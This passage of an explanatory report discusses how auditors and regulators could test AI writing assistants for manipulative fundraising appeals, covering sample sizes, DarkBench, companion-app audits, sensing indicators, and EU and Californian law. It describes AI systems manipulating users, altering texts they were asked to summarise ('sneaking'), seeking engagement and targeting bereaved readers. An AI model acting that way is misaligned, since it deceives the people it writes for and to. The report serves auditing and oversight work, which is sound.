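This test needs many letters. If an auditor finds no inventions in *n* letters, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To rule out a rate of one in a thousand, they need 3,000 letters at the highest level of force. The test needs few readers, because software could do the first sorting and people could check whatever it flags and a sample of the rest.

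Checking each claim separately won't catch a letter that misleads through true statements, such as the one with the empty chairs and unopened post. The auditor should also ask some readers what they now believe, for instance whether the patient has children, and compare their answers with the facts. For the widower story, the auditor should list only claims about the real world, such as what morphine does.

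### Readers at greater risk

An average can hide harm to a minority, so the auditor has to compare a letter's effects on different kinds of readers, which takes a larger sample. Detecting a rise from 26% to 36% takes about 330 readers per group. Showing that a letter's effect is ten points larger among bereaved donors than among others takes about 2,600 readers, half of them bereaved. About 650 of the bereaved readers would receive a letter that the auditor suspects is exploitative.

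A safer test is to ask for the same appeal twice, once for the charity's general mailing list and once for people who lost a parent this year, and compare the tactics in the two letters. No bereaved person has to read either. The auditor should also vary the personal details, because a system may single out a small minority, as Williams and colleagues' chatbot did. This method can reveal that the assistant treats bereaved people differently, but not that an identical letter affects them more.

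### Existing benchmarks

One ready-made test of related behaviour is DarkBench, published by Esben Kran and colleagues in 2025. It has 660 prompts designed to bring out six kinds of manipulative or harmful conduct, including flattery, favouring the developer's products and encouraging users to become attached to the chatbot. Other language models score the answers. Models from five companies showed such conduct in 48% of conversations on average. The most common kind, at 79%, was "sneaking", which here means changing the meaning of a text that the user wanted summarized or reworded. Newer models have since appeared, so those scores are a poor guide to current assistants.

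De Freitas and colleagues audited companion apps by saying goodbye to them. Anyone can repeat this audit on a new model, so it could serve as a benchmark for engagement-seeking.

Both tests measure how a system treats the writer, not the reader. An assistant could be honest with the fundraiser, let them log off without protest, and still write draft B for fifty thousand donors. The sneaking measure comes closest to protecting readers, because an assistant that alters a fundraiser's facts may also mislead donors. But it would not catch an assistant that faithfully polishes a lie the fundraiser supplied.

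### Indicators, switches and logs

Wei and colleagues make three recommendations for systems that adapt to bodily data.

They want a persistent sign that shows when an agent has access to the data and when it is using them. The sign should describe where the data go, because a label such as "you seem sad" would present a guess as a fact. On the hospice's page, a donor could see that the next paragraph depends on their pulse. But the paragraph may still sway them, and the sign doesn't show what the paragraph would have said without the pulse data. A printed letter from an assistant trained on other people's reactions would carry no sign, because nothing is sensing its reader.

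They also want a real mode without sensing, which people can choose at any point without losing the service. It should remove the instructions as well as the data, which fits their preliminary result that some replies looked adapted with the instruction alone. This would protect donors who use it, but others will leave the default in place, and the version without sensing could still contain an invented daughter.

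Finally, Wei and colleagues recommend logging which signals were available, when the model received them and which instructions were active. Outsiders could use this log to reconstruct what happened. But their own records did not explain why people found the chatbot more persuasive. A log of inputs would also omit the effect on donors, so the hospice should keep the text each donor saw and what they gave. The combined records would link people's heartbeats to their donations and would need their own protection.

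### The European Union's rules

The main law on these practices is the EU's AI Act of 2024, which *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended in July 2026. The Act can apply to a British hospice if donors in the EU read what its AI system produces.

Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. This wording is in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. *Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the conditions are cumulative, so the ban covers only systems that meet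 all of them.

The ban covers systems that have the distorting effect as well as those intended to have it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that it can apply without any intention to manipulate. So if an assistant picked up a manipulative trick in training, a regulator need not prove that the assistant or its developer meant to mislead anyone.

Draft B is deceptive and makes people give money they would have kept, but losing fifty pounds is probably not significant harm for most donors. A regulator would have a stronger case if people gave away their rent money, or if losses across a large group counted together. It may also matter who invented the daughter, because the deception is mainly the fundraiser's if the fundraiser made her up and the assistant only improved the sentences. Ordinary laws on fraud and misleading fundraising suit draft B better,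 and they apply whether or not anyone used AI.

Draft A is much safer. According to *Recital 29*, an explanatory note at the start of the Act, common and legitimate commercial practices such as lawful advertising are not in themselves harmful manipulation. The widower story is safer still because it contains no request to readers.

A separate ban protects people from systems that exploit their age, disability or "specific social or economic situation". A donor in severe poverty could qualify. Grief is not on the list, so a lawyer would have to argue that a recent bereavement is a social situation. This ban, too, applies only when there is significant harm.

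### Emotion recognition in the EU

The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data produced by technical processing of their physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The text published by the Council of the European Union in 2024 explains that pain and fatigue are not emotions under this definition, and that detecting a smile doesn't count as emotion recognition unless the system uses it to infer an emotion.

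The pulse-driven page is a borderline case. A system that labels a donor "sad" falls under the definition. One that keeps whatever raised the pulse arguably infers nothing, although a regulator might answer that it infers an intention to give when it times the donation button. Lawyers could also argue over whether a pulse reading is biometric data. The Act's definition of biometric data does not require that the data identify anyone, but under the explanatory notes it should be interpreted in light of EU data protection law, whose definition does require identification.

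If the page does count, three sets of rules are relevant:

- **Workplaces and schools.** Inferring emotions there is banned, except for medical or safety reasons. This would rule out scoring the hospice's employees as they read drafts at work, but it doesn't protect donors at home.
- **Notice.** Organisations that use emotion recognition must tell the people exposed to it, as *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal commentary, summarizes. The hospice would have to inform donors about the sensing.
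- **High-risk systems.** Emotion recognition is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which brings duties such as risk management, human oversight and automatic logs.

The bans on manipulation and on emotion inference at work have applied since 2 February 2025, and the 2026 amendment left them in place. It also banned AI systems that produce non-consensual sexual images of people or child abuse material, effective 2 December 2026. The duty to notify people about emotion recognition has applied since 2 August 2026. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, explains that the amendment gave extra time for marking AI-generated content but not for the other transparency duties.

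The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. A system on the market by then is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. The hospice could therefore launch its page in 2027 and avoid those duties for years, but it would still have to give notice.

The Act regulates training more lightly. It does not apply to research and testing before a product's release, except for testing in real-world conditions. It still covers emotion-recognition software that a developer buys to score volunteers, even if the developer uses it only for research. EU data protection law applies throughout.

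### Neural and emotional data in the United States

California's AB 1883 is the state law that deals most directly with inferring emotion. The Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) announced its signing on 30 September 2026. The law forbids employers to use AI surveillance tools to recognize, infer or predict employees' emotional states, or to collect their neural data (CalMatters, *AB 1883*, 2026). The Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can enforce it, with a penalty of up to $500 per violation. The law exempts some work on aircraft, defence and space that federal rules or contracts require.

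The law has no stated start date. California laws generally take effect on the following 1 January, as the law firm Wiley notes in *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*, so this one would take effect on 1 January 2027.

An earlier version of the law also banned most facial recognition and drawing inferences from how workers walk, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, but legislators later removed those bans. The final law would stop a Californian publisher from scoring its editors' faces as they read manuscripts, but it does not protect people who read the finished book or receive an appeal letter. A developer who pays people to read drafts while wearing sensors would need to know whether they are legally employees.

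Other state laws treat neural data as sensitive personal information. Colorado passed the first in 2024, and California amended its consumer privacy act the same year. Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. These laws give people rights over how companies use such data, but they don't clearly cover most of the signals a writing assistant might use. AB 1883, for example, defines neural data as measurements of activity in the central or peripheral nervous system and excludes anything inferred from other information. A headset that records brain waves clearly qualifies, but a watch that measures blood flow probably doesn't. Skin conductance is debatable because it reflects sweat, which nerves control. California's consumer privacy act also applies mainly to for-profit businesses, so it usually wouldn't cover the hospice itself.

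| Case | EU ban on manipulation | EU rules on emotion recognition | California's AB 1883 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widower story in print | No | No | No |
| Draft A in print | No | No | No |
| Draft B in print | Only with significant harm | No | No |
| Draft A rewritten from the donor's pulse | Only with significant harm | Notice now and high-risk duties later, if it infers emotions or intentions | No |
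| Hospice employees' faces scored as they read drafts at work | Only with significant harm | Banned | Banned, if the hospice is in California |

### Getting access

The first three rows would look the same if the assistant had been trained to maximize readers' heart rates. The EU requires notice to people whose emotions a system is inferring, but not to people who read a letter shaped by someone else's emotions. An outsider who suspects this kind of training could test the assistant's letters but could not demand the version trained without readers' emotional reactions.

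The EU's AI Office, which supervises parts of the AI Act, may be able to audit a writing assistant. The 2026 amendment lets it order companies to give access to their systems, explain them and keep relevant data. It can also appoint independent auditors. These powers mainly cover systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, which would include the writing assistants of the largest AI companies. But the AI Office can use them only to enforce the Act. If most donors said they would rather not have been moved by a letter, that alone would not violate it.
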